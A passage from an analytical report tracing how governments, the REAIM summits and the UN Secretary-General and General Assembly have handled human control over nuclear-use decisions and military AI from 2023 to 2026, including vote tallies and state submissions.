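The reservation about a world without nuclear weapons, which was not in the February 2023 declaration, partly answers the objection that such sentences make the weapons respectable. A government that belongs to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons could point to it and say that it had conceded nothing on disarmament. But the reservation is weak because the governments speak of an "ultimate goal", whereas Article VI of the NPT is a legal obligation to negotiate, and the three Western powers had acknowledged "disarmament obligations" in their 2022 paper. The text also kept the word "sovereign", which is awkward for any party to the prohibition treaty.

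The support for the Seoul document casts some doubt on the usual account that the clause was dropped from the American declaration in 2023 because it put governments off. The declaration, without the clause, had 58 endorsers in November 2024, while the Seoul document, which included it, had 61 supporters on the day it was issued. If the clause itself had put governments off, the Seoul number should have been clearly lower. The comparison is rough, since governments may have found it easier to follow South Korea than the United States, and the reservation may have won over some of the doubters. If it did, adding the same dozen or so words to the declaration might have saved the clause there too.

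RSIS (2025) identified human control over nuclear use as one of three points in the Blueprint that could help to develop norms on military AI. Reporters tended to overstate this point. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) described the document as a promise to keep nuclear weapons solely in human control. The governments had made no such promise, and "human control and involvement" in critical steps leaves plenty of room for machines in other steps.

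### Why China stayed out

China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that day. Its reasons can only be inferred, but the most likely one is the nuclear paragraph, since China had endorsed the Call to Action, which had no such paragraph. Two months after Seoul, Xi Jinping agreed to a narrower sentence with Joe Biden in Lima, so China may have objected to the scope of the Seoul paragraph rather than its principle.

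The nuclear paragraph cannot be the whole explanation, because China also declined to endorse the A Coruña document, which no longer included that paragraph. China seems to object to something about REAIM itself. The hosts have been the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, all American allies, and the nuclear wording in Seoul came directly from a Western working paper. In late 2025 China voted for General Assembly resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, which the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored. It was apparently willing to support a text from those two governments at the United Nations.

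### What the Global Commission asked for

The Global Commission on REAIM, which the Dutch had launched in 2023, published its report in September 2025, between the second and third summits. It had 17 commissioners and a chair, Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister. The commissioners included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. In the second of the report's five core recommendations, they went further than the Seoul paragraph in one respect, urging states to agree, "at a legally binding level", that people should keep control of the decision to authorise nuclear use.

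No REAIM summit had asked for anything binding on this subject. The recommendation's scope, however, is narrower than in Seoul, because the commissioners covered the decision to authorise use but not the information behind it, much as Biden and Xi had done. In their explanation, they widen the scope slightly to "critical decisions about the use of nuclear weapons", but do not specify which decisions those are.

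The explanation also contradicts the heading's call for binding commitments. The commissioners wrote that states should pursue these commitments through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement", so a state could follow the explanation by issuing a non-binding declaration. The recommendation may be a compromise between commissioners who wanted a treaty and others who thought one was hopeless, but that is a guess.

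In a footnote, the commissioners also state that all five nuclear-weapon states "have all committed" to human control through national, bilateral or multilateral agreements, but neither of the two sources they cite involves Russia. One is the 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the other is a news report on Biden and Xi. Russia's first known public statement on the point came in its 2026 report to the NPT parties, after the commission had published.

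In remarks on the report, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2025) took "particular note" of the call for a legally binding instrument and urged states to use every available forum, including the General Assembly and the NPT review process. UNODA's *Responsible by Design* describes a UN event at which Horowitz also spoke of the need for a binding instrument.

### A Coruña, February 2026: the paragraph dropped

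Spain hosted the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026. The outcome document, Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), has 28 paragraphs, none of which contains the word "nuclear". It entirely omits the Seoul paragraph on nuclear weapons, along with the sentences about AI and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The text does not repeat the paragraph on human control over nuclear use, though it could be read as including that principle by reference. The governments build on the Call to Action and the Blueprint and say the time has come for "operationalization of the principles reflected in these documents", and human control over nuclear use is one of those principles. But none of the actions the text then lists for states and others concerns nuclear weapons. The governments restated other principles that earlier summits had settled, including compliance with international law and the accountability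 of individuals, so they did not leave this one out simply to avoid repetition.

The closest replacement is a paragraph on decision-support systems, the software that sorts information and suggests options to commanders. Such systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". This would cover the menu of strike options that Kimball imagines on a President's screen. The rule is still weaker than the one in Seoul, where governments treated nuclear use as a case that always needed human control. Here they add that the nature and degree of human involvement should be appropriate to the context, the function and the risks and benefits. In another paragraph they consider crisis communications to reduce the risk of unintended escalation, again without naming nuclear forces.

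The governments "take note" of the commission's report, a diplomatic formula that neither approves nor rejects it, and single out its emphasis on responsible design, risk-based governance and oversight. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, the commission's secretariat, presents this reference as proof of the commission's direct contribution to policy (HCSS 2026). That contribution did not extend to nuclear decisions. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compared the report with Pathways to Action and found two of the report's five core recommendations there. The missing three are the binding agreement on nuclear decisions, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

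The omission was almost certainly deliberate. The foreign and defence ministries of all three REAIM hosts, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, had sent comments on the commission's work before publication, so they knew about the recommendation. Five commissioners then presented the report in plenary at the summit.

At least three nuclear-armed states have themselves endorsed the omitted condition. France and the United Kingdom volunteered it in 2022, and the United States joined them, endorsed it again in Seoul, and restated it as national policy in its report to the NPT parties in spring 2026. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, but this explanation is too simple for these three. They seem to dislike other states writing the condition for them, or acquiring a text with which to question them about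 it.

Recent events at the United Nations probably mattered more. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command and control, with France, the United Kingdom and the United States voting against. Two months later, the governments at A Coruña listed developments since the Seoul summit. They included the two General Assembly resolutions on military AI in general and the talks on autonomous weapons, but not resolution 80/23. If the drafters had considered human control over nuclear weapons settled, or now a matter for the UN, mentioning 80/23 would have been the natural way to say so. It seems more likely that they left it out to avoid a dispute.

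Spain's stated aim suggests a milder explanation for the omission. According to its Foreign Ministry's *Summit 2026*, Spain wanted "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" to put agreed principles into practice, and it is hard to write practical steps on nuclear command that nuclear-armed states would publicly accept. Either way, leaving the subject out did not win over the states whose endorsement mattered most.

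### The fall in support

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | Not mentioned |
| Supporters announced at the summit | More than 60 | 61 | 35 |
| Later count | 58 | 63 | 45 |
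| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, of which France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan are nuclear-armed. That is a little over half of the countries that attended, whereas about two thirds of the states at the Seoul roundtable had signed by the end of that summit.

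Several delegates blamed the state of relations between the United States and Europe. Some governments were unsure how the alliance would look in a year or two and hesitated to sign any joint text. RSIS also cites the worry at the time that Washington might annex Greenland. The list of signatories gives this account modest support. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia, did not sign, but Finland, Norway and Romania, which are almost as exposed, did.

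Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the difficulty as a "prisoner's dilemma". Governments want responsible limits, but none wants to accept them while its adversaries do not, and he said Russia and China were moving very fast. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, thought some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. Her explanation has some merit, since Pathways to Action does cover testing, audit trails and training. But its firmest-sounding measures are heavily qualified. For instance, it proposes exploring visits to one another's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security". Any government that found this too demanding was probably already inclined to stay away.

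The organisers had planned the 2026 summit for the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks REAIM lost some momentum because of the delay. In the meantime, the Trump administration's distrust of international rules on AI became settled policy. Just Security notes that the United States supports REAIM less than it did, but has not rejected it as flatly as it rejects a UN role in governing AI.

RSIS calls it misleading to blame the rival discussions at the General Assembly, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolutions there and meant them to complement the summits. The sponsors' intent does not show how other governments saw those discussions, and a foreign ministry with few arms control staff might well prefer the forum where every state has a seat. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, told the A Coruña plenary that REAIM was at an "inflection point" now that UN processes were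 growing (UNIDIR, 2026).

When the summit closed, nobody had offered to host another. Kenya has since said that it will host one in Nairobi in April 2027. Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit and endorsed Pathways to Action, and if it wants to restore the nuclear paragraph, it can use wording that 61 governments have already supported. RSIS would prefer future summits to move away from outcome documents and concentrate on putting limits into practice, which would leave no document to include the paragraph in.

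## The UN Secretary-General's documents and the Pact for the Future

Russia has never taken part in a REAIM summit, and China did not endorse the only REAIM document that mentions nuclear weapons. Both vote at the United Nations, where Secretary-General António Guterres began asking states in July 2023 to agree that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Fourteen months later, the member states adopted the Pact for the Future, a long statement of shared aims that does not include that principle.

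### From autonomous weapons to nuclear weapons

Guterres's earlier calls for human control concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a further human order. In his disarmament agenda of May 2018, *Securing Our Common Future*, he urged states to make sure that people stay in control of the use of force. He addressed nuclear weapons separately in the agenda, pressing the states that have them to reduce the risk of their use and return to disarmament talks.

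In a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, member states asked the Secretary-General for recommendations on global threats. He responded with a report and then a series of policy briefs to prepare for a Summit of the Future in September 2024. One of the briefs was *A New Agenda for Peace*. According to Stop Killer Robots, 33 states sent written contributions to it, and eleven of them, including China, France and Russia, raised autonomous weapons or the military use of AI and other new technologies.

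On 18 July 2023, two days before Guterres presented the brief, Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) called the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons "deeply alarming" and previewed the brief's recommendations. In addition to those recommendations, he asked states to accept as a general principle that nuclear weapons need human control, which "should never be withdrawn".

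By Guterres's own account, then, the brief's recommendations did not include the principle. He did not mention it at the launch on 20 July either. The *Secretary-General's remarks at the launch of the Policy Brief* place nuclear weapons under the first of five priorities and AI under the fourth, without connecting the two.

Guterres gave no source for the principle, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States had stated it in their pledge a year earlier, and the United States had put the same words into its Political Declaration in February 2023. His office may have taken the idea from them. If so, it dropped the references to "sovereign decisions" and "responsible practices", which disarmament advocates disliked. A party to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons could agree with his sentence more comfortably than with the three governments' wording.

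### What he asked of all states and what he asked of the nuclear-armed ones

Guterres asked all states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban lethal autonomous weapons working without human control. His brief also called for rules on all other autonomous weapons, according to *Digital technologies in UN Secretary-General's Policy Brief*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. He asked for a pledge from the nuclear-armed states not to use their weapons and for a principle on human control. For military AI in general, he asked states to start a multilateral process to develop "norms, rules and principles".

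The Secretary-General addressed one demand only to the nuclear-armed states, saying that until they eliminate their weapons they "must commit to never use them". This goes much further than requiring human control, because a government that kept such a promise would have no launch decision to hand over to a machine. No nuclear-armed state has made this promise.

Guterres asked all states to agree on a norm of human control over nuclear weapons, which the nuclear-armed states would then be expected to follow, but he set no deadline. He did not ask the nuclear-armed states to publish a pledge, as the Stockholm Initiative did in 2025, and he did not propose a treaty.

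The Secretary-General never explained why he wanted a treaty for autonomous drones and only a principle for nuclear missiles. Part of the reason was probably that governments had been discussing autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2018 and 2019 had agreed on guiding principles that a treaty could build on. A system that launched nuclear missiles by itself would be a weapon without human control in the ordinary sense, but that convention is about conventional arms. He may also have avoided requesting a treaty with rules for launching nuclear weapons because he wants the weapons abolished, though this is a guess.

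### How his wording changed

Guterres returned to the subject several times, and the amount of NC3 that his words covered varied.

| Date | Occasion | What he asked for | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Security Council debate on AI | Human agency and control, never to be withdrawn | Nuclear weapons in general |
| October 2023 | Newspaper article | Humans in control of the weapons and responsible for any decision to use them | The weapons and the decision |
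| June 2024 | Message to the Arms Control Association | Agreement by all countries that humans make the decision, not machines or algorithms | The decision |
| December 2024 | Security Council debate on AI | No integration of AI with nuclear weapons | Possibly all of NC3 |
| September 2025 | Security Council debate on AI | Decisions on use rest with humans until the weapons are gone | The decision |

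The October 2023 wording comes from *New arms race brewing* (2023), an article in the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune that appears to be Guterres's own text. In it, he also asked for a dialogue on how nuclear weapons interact with AI and other new technologies.

The Secretary-General made his most sweeping request in December 2024. According to a United Nations transcript, he told the Security Council that integrating AI with nuclear weapons was "particularly alarming" and that "[w]e must avoid it at all costs". Taken literally, this is a call for a ban that would require armed forces to remove AI from the analysis of early-warning data as well as from the launch. That went well beyond the sentence Biden and Xi had agreed on in Lima a month before. But he may have meant less, since he went on to say that humanity's fate must never be left to "the black box of an algorithm" and that humans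 must keep control of decision-making functions. This suggests he was worried mainly about machines making the decision.

By September 2025 the Secretary-General was again calling for human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States or China could accept that position without changing any part of its command system, because both had accepted nearly the same one in Lima. Critics of AI in early warning can cite his 2024 speech and governments that have installed such software can cite his 2025 speech, which makes him less useful as an authority.

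### What states kept in the Pact for the Future

The General Assembly adopted the Pact on 22 September 2024 without a vote on the text, after a large majority had refused to consider a late Russian amendment. Like any Assembly resolution, the Pact is not legally binding, but it shows which of Guterres's proposals could get through a negotiation among all 193 members.

| Subject | What Guterres asked for in July 2023 | What states agreed in the Pact |
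|---|---|---|
| Nuclear disarmament | All states urgently recommit to a world free of nuclear weapons | They recommit to the goal of total elimination |
| Use of nuclear weapons | Nuclear-armed states promise never to use them | No such promise; states will take all possible steps to prevent nuclear war and honour existing security assurances |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | All states agree on a general principle | Nothing |
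| Autonomous weapons | All states conclude a treaty by 2026 | They will press on with existing talks towards an instrument, whose nature they leave open |
| Military AI in general | All states join a process to develop norms, rules and principles | They will keep assessing its risks and opportunities |

States kept the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, which most of them had endorsed many times. They weakened or dropped the specific commitments and dates the Secretary-General had asked for, much as the drafters at the 2022 NPT Review Conference had done with the clause on technology.

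The principle of human control disappeared altogether, although it would have been a smaller concession for the nuclear-weapon states than a promise of non-use. One explanation is that states dealt with nuclear weapons in one action of the Pact and with new technologies in another, as Guterres had done at the launch of his brief, so a proposal that belonged to both subjects had no obvious place in either.

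The need for everyone's consent is probably a better explanation. Twelve days before the Assembly adopted the Pact, the Seoul REAIM summit had issued its paragraph on human control over nuclear use without the support of China or Russia. The Pact needed wording that both countries, and the states that distrust any praise for well-run arsenals, could let pass. China did not accept the principle in a joint text with Washington until Lima, two months after the Pact.

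The Pact lets a state that wants to discuss AI in early warning argue that the topic falls under the agreed assessment of military AI or the agreed steps to prevent nuclear war. States also asked the Secretary-General to keep reporting to them on new technologies and international security.

### What the Secretary-General can and cannot do

Guterres offered the brief's recommendations only "for the consideration of" member states, according to *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), a notice from the International Dialogue on Peacebuilding and Statebuilding, a forum on countries in conflict. He cannot make a nuclear-armed state answer questions about its command system or allow an inspection of it.

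Guterres can repeat a phrase before audiences that include every government until diplomats find it familiar. By October 2026, India was using a very similar phrase, though it had not committed itself in any of the texts discussed so far. Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the First Committee that India supports the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times (2026). The newspaper presented the Pact for the Future as background to his statement, although the Pact contains no such principle. Biden and Xi, the Seoul summit and the General Assembly had also used similar words by then, so it would be rash to credit India's position to Guterres, the only one of them who did not speak for a government.

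The Secretary-General can also write reports when states ask for them. In December 2024 the General Assembly requested one on military AI, and his report recommended that states set up a dedicated process on the subject. He can also convene experts, as he did in 2023 with an advisory body on AI governance. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, which he praised in the Security Council a month later, but both deal only with civilian uses, so states can't use them to discuss nuclear command.

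### The Security Council debate of September 2025

South Korea, which held the Security Council's presidency in September 2025, convened an open debate on AI on the 24th, chaired by its president, Lee Jae-myung. The UN held several meetings on AI that month, and *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes them as part of a major effort to weigh the technology's risks and benefits. At the debate, Guterres set out four priorities. Under the first, human control over the use of force, he said that until states eliminate nuclear weapons, any decision on their use "must rest with humans, not machines".

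Only two of the Council's 15 members connected AI with nuclear weapons in any detail, and neither was a permanent member. The United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence*, a machine-generated transcript, records Timothy Kabba, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, listing nuclear command and control among the areas where generative AI threatens peace without enough "human agency in the process". The UN's press summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, omits this remark.

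Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that in that year's fighting between India and Pakistan, one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous munitions and cruise missiles able to carry nuclear warheads against another. He evidently meant India. He argued that AI shortens the time for decisions and leaves less room for diplomacy. He proposed "strategic communication on AI-nuclear intersections", presumably meaning that rivals should talk to each other about how they use AI around their nuclear forces. He wanted a ban on military AI that lacks meaningful human control, but he made no specific promise about Pakistan's own nuclear weapons.

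None of the five permanent members replied to Guterres's sentence on nuclear decisions. This does not amount to a rejection, since ministers had come with prepared statements on a very wide subject, and four of the five had already accepted human control elsewhere. Their statements do show how much they wanted from the UN on military AI:

- Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States "totally reject[s]" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He also praised AI for giving "war fighters and statesmen alike" faster decisions and a better picture of events, which is the kind of help that could reach a President during a missile warning.
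- China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that AI must remain under human control and asked major countries in particular to be prudent with military uses. He named autonomous weapons but not nuclear ones.
- France agreed with Guterres that no autonomous weapon should take a decision of life or death. It wanted the expert talks on such weapons to continue after 2026, the year by which he had wanted a treaty.
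- David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, warned of miscalculation and unintended escalation, and welcomed the Secretary-General's report on military AI.

More surprisingly, South Korea's own statement did not repeat the nuclear paragraph from the Seoul summit document. Lee mentioned the summit and suggested that AI could help to monitor the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Slovenia asked for regular briefings to the Council on AI and security, which Guterres could provide without anyone's agreement on substance.

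Russia's representative objected to holding the discussion in the Security Council and doubted that AI in general fell within its mandate. He said that the Council has only 15 members, too many of them Western, and that it was "at the very least premature" to move the discussion of AI's effects on disarmament there. He said such subjects belonged in specialised bodies where all countries take part equally, such as the expert group on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission. Many states outside the Council would sympathise with that argument. But later that autumn Russia also opposed the resolution on AI in nuclear command in the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote.

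## General Assembly resolutions on military AI in general

The Netherlands and South Korea brought military AI to the General Assembly in autumn 2024, a few weeks after they had hosted the Seoul summit. Every UN member has a vote there, including Russia and China, which had not endorsed the Seoul document. The Assembly had already adopted several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI but none on military uses, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The two governments' resolution left out the nuclear paragraph in the Seoul document.

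### What resolution 79/239 asks for

UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to decommissioning. It encourages states to keep assessing the technology's implications for peace and security and to hold exchanges on its responsible use, and it calls on them to help developing countries voluntarily. The provision with the most practical effect asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them in 2025, concentrating on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons, which a group of experts in Geneva already discusses.

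The resolution never uses the word "nuclear". It lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the dangers of military AI, and mentions the need for safeguards, including measures on "human judgment and control over the use of force". A government could argue that this covers nuclear strikes, but the phrase is in the preamble, and each state may choose its own safeguards. The resolution also notes the Security Council's 2023 debate on AI, but does not repeat the request Guterres made there for human control over nuclear weapons.

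The sponsors probably left nuclear weapons out to win votes. The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that the approach should include as many positions as possible, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Seoul paragraph would not have helped, because China had not endorsed the document that contained it. More than 60 delegations co-sponsored the text. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 22 states named on the General Assembly's October 2024 draft.

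The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record.

### Who raised nuclear command in the 2025 report

The UN Secretary-General published his report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, in June 2025. Its annexes reproduce the views received by 11 April from 31 states, the European Union and a range of organisations. The United States, which had sponsored the resolution under Biden, is not among the 31 states.

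At least ten of these states connected AI with nuclear weapons:

| State | What it wrote |
|---|---|
| Chile and South Korea | People should keep control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (the Seoul wording) |
| Japan | The other nuclear-weapon states should follow the three-power pledge of 2022 |
| Greece | People must oversee and take part in decisions on nuclear deterrence and use, with safeguards against cyberattack |
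| Germany | AI in nuclear command and control might seriously affect strategic stability or escalation |
| New Zealand and Indonesia | Meaningful human control must extend to nuclear weapons and their delivery systems until states eliminate them |
| Peru | The effect of AI on nuclear weapons is a reason to stress meaningful human control |
| Egypt | More autonomous nuclear weapons would create unknown risks |
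| Pakistan | States should keep meaningful human control over decisions on use and negotiate further measures |

South Korea was therefore willing to repeat the sentence on nuclear weapons under its own name, but not to include it in a resolution for which it wanted other states' support. Japan's request is the most pointed, because China and Russia were the only states left for it to address. Neither of these US allies asked the United States for anything it had not already promised.

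Indonesia held that any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons violates international law, and urged the nuclear-armed states to reconsider their dependence on them. It also asked those states to keep "meaningful human control", but acknowledged in its submission that governments still have to agree on what "meaningful" entails in practice. Until they do, a nuclear-armed state could accept Indonesia's demand and define the term itself.

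Egypt proposed that governments concentrate on command and control and target selection, and give less attention to intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, which it considered less disruptive. These priorities would weaken any discussion of nuclear warning, because a false alarm in nuclear forces would begin with surveillance.

Pakistan gave the fullest account of the danger. It argued that nuclear deterrence depends on human rationality, perception and political judgement, which automation could reduce or remove. It warned that better AI surveillance could convince a government that it knew where a rival's nuclear forces were and could destroy them first. That danger remains even if people make every decision, because they may act on false confidence. Pakistan also noted that wars could start because an early-warning system malfunctioned or someone tampered with it.

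To deal with these risks, Pakistan wanted the Conference on Disarmament to set up a subsidiary body. It had proposed a new agenda item on military AI there in 2023. The measures it suggested negotiating were:

- a commitment to keep human control, and not to replace human judgement, in decisions on nuclear use;
- a ban on using AI to manipulate data in other states' NC3 or to target those systems;
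- restraint in deploying AI capabilities that could initiate pre-emptive strikes.

The ban resembles the Stockholm Initiative's request, made the same month, that the five nuclear-weapon states not interfere with one another's NC3. Pakistan's version would also bind India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, all members of the Conference. The Conference decides by consensus, which Pakistan considers an advantage because it protects every state's vital security interests. That rule would also allow India or any other member to prevent the talks from starting.

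China, France, India, Israel and Russia did not mention nuclear weapons in their submissions. Neither did Mexico in April 2025, although it proposed resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, later that year. Its main concern in April was a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, but it also warned that calling military AI "responsible" should not imply acceptance of autonomous, AI-enabled military capabilities. Ireland and New Zealand had made a similar objection about nuclear threats in the NPT meetings.

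In its submission, dated 10 April 2025, Russia rejected terms such as "meaningful human control". The Arms Control Association dates the submission to December 2024, which is the date of the resolution. Russia "welcomes" the adoption of the resolution, although it had voted against it. It argues that existing law is sufficient, that no new restrictions are justified, and that the subject should be handled by the experts on autonomous weapons and in the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all UN members.

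In his summary, Guterres reported that "several States" stressed human control over nuclear weapons and expressed concern about AI in NC3. He also mentioned the three Western powers' commitment without naming the countries. In his conclusions, he urged all states with nuclear weapons to agree that any decision on their use "be made by humans, not machines". This recommendation applied to all nine nuclear-armed states but did not address the information on which such a decision would be based. He also recommended that the Assembly take concrete steps towards a dedicated process on military AI, open to all states.

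### Resolution 80/58 and the American vote against it

In autumn 2025, the Netherlands and South Korea put forward a new resolution, 80/58, that was more modest than what Guterres had proposed. In it, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on his report, covering opportunities, dangers, proposed rules and next steps. According to the Arms Control Association, the meeting was to last three days, and the UN disarmament office would summarise it for the Assembly's 2026 session.

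The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* describes no provision on nuclear weapons in this text. Mexico had already tabled its own draft on nuclear weapons, so the sponsors had little reason to risk losing votes by adding a provision.

| Vote on military AI in general | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
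| General Assembly, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 163 | 5 | 5 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |

The 2025 committee figure comes from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025); the Arms Control Association gives 166 votes in favour. In the Assembly, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Israel and the United States had both voted for the 2024 resolution. France and the United Kingdom did not join them in opposing the 2025 one.

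The Assembly also voted separately on 14 paragraphs of the general resolution on military AI, and none drew more than four votes against or eleven abstentions. At the same meeting, Mexico's resolution on nuclear command received 118 votes in favor, 49 fewer than the general resolution. Much of the agreement on military AI evidently depends on excluding nuclear weapons.

The American delegation objected that the resolution could lead to centralised global control of AI. Resolution 80/58 only sets up three days of informal talks, which cannot regulate anybody. The objection makes more sense as a worry about the next step, because Guterres had recommended a dedicated process and several governments had told him they wanted a standing working group or binding rules. But the United States could have voted for the talks and opposed a regulatory body if anyone proposed one.

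The stated reason for the American vote does not concern nuclear weapons, and the vote is poor evidence of American policy on them. A few months later, the same administration promised the parties to the NPT that it would keep a human in the loop on the use of nuclear weapons.

### The Geneva exchange of June 2026

Governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend. Klare reports that most of the discussion concerned conventional operations, including the kind of software American forces had used that year to help find targets in Iran. Many participants feared that faster combat decisions would leave too little time for human judgement and raise the risk of unintended escalation.

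According to Klare, "numerous" participants extended the warning to nuclear command and control, stressing that people, not machines, must decide on nuclear use. He does not name them or separate governments from campaigners, so his account suggests the principle was popular at the meeting but leaves unclear which nuclear-armed states, if any, affirmed it there. He describes no discussion of the harder question of how much AI early-warning systems should contain.

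The participants also considered responses to military AI in general. These ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Read literally, that pledge would cover a nuclear launch. States without nuclear weapons could also make it about their own forces, unlike a promise about nuclear command. The participants reached no consensus on any of these ideas, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures.

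Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. Song Si-Jin, the South Korean ambassador, proposed that states spend the following months considering steps for the Assembly to discuss that autumn. The exchange produced no text on military AI and no commitment on nuclear weapons.

### AI in the yearly nuclear resolutions

The Assembly also votes on many nuclear resolutions each autumn, often repeating earlier texts with small changes. A sentence on human control in one of these would reach governments that never attend meetings on AI. In 2025, however, only resolutions 80/58 and 80/23 mentioned AI in their titles.

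In 2025 the Assembly adopted Japan's resolution on a "common roadmap" to a world without nuclear weapons by 147 votes to 5, with 26 abstentions. The UN's summary mentions preventing nuclear use, avoiding inflammatory rhetoric and honouring promises not to attack states without nuclear weapons, but not AI or human control. The next version passed in committee in October 2026 by 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions. The Jiji Press report mentions the failed NPT Review Conference and the duty to negotiate on disarmament, but not AI. Both accounts are short and could omit a passing reference to AI, because the resolution is long. States asked for separate votes on 18 paragraphs of the 2025 version alone.

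Japan had asked the other nuclear-weapon states in April 2025 to match the three Western powers' pledge, and it could have put the same request in this resolution. That probably would not have persuaded them, because China and Russia vote against the resolution. The United States and France abstained in 2026.

India's yearly resolution, "Reducing nuclear danger", would suit the subject better. Neither its title nor its voting record refers to AI, though the text could still contain a paragraph on it. India told the First Committee in October 2026 that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it could add that statement to its resolution for the Assembly to endorse. But 50 states voted against the resolution in 2025, after France, the United Kingdom and the United States called for a vote. These three already accept human control, but they would be asked to support it in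 a text they reject for other reasons.

In 2025, the Assembly adopted no resolution devoted to lowering the alert levels of nuclear weapons, so there was no such text that could have mentioned AI.

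## General Assembly resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command and control

In autumn 2025 the First Committee considered two draft resolutions on military AI. The draft from the Netherlands and South Korea excluded nuclear weapons, and Mexico's dealt only with them. Mexico's draft became resolution 80/23, the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI in nuclear command and control. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, although several had already accepted the principle of human control.

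### How Mexico brought the text

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025, a month after Guterres's report on military AI. Its delegate gave the July date when presenting the draft on 30 October, and credited the Non-Aligned Movement and individual states with raising the concern in earlier debates (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

Mexico sponsored the draft of 16 October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland joined later, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the draft. None of the 16 sponsors is a nuclear-armed state or a NATO member.

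Mexico told the committee that the text would cost nothing and would set up no new mechanism or process. The UN was short of money that year, and at the same session Russia and the United States both cited cost when they opposed another draft, which would create a group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. Despite Mexico's assurance about cost, neither country voted for its text.

The consultations made the text milder. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that it "had to give up on a considerable portion of its ambitious and robust outlook", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland welcomed the process, saying Mexico had made the text more focused and balanced to broaden support. Japan also praised the revisions.

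None of the three named the passages that changed, so the concessions can only be guessed from the final wording. One may be the word "possible" in the title, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. Egypt and Zimbabwe told the committee that the risks were real, not merely possible. Others may be the paragraph on the opportunities AI offers, and the words "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security" in the request that governments report on their policies. Drafters at the 2022 NPT Review Conference had used the same security reservation to weaken their text on risk reduction.

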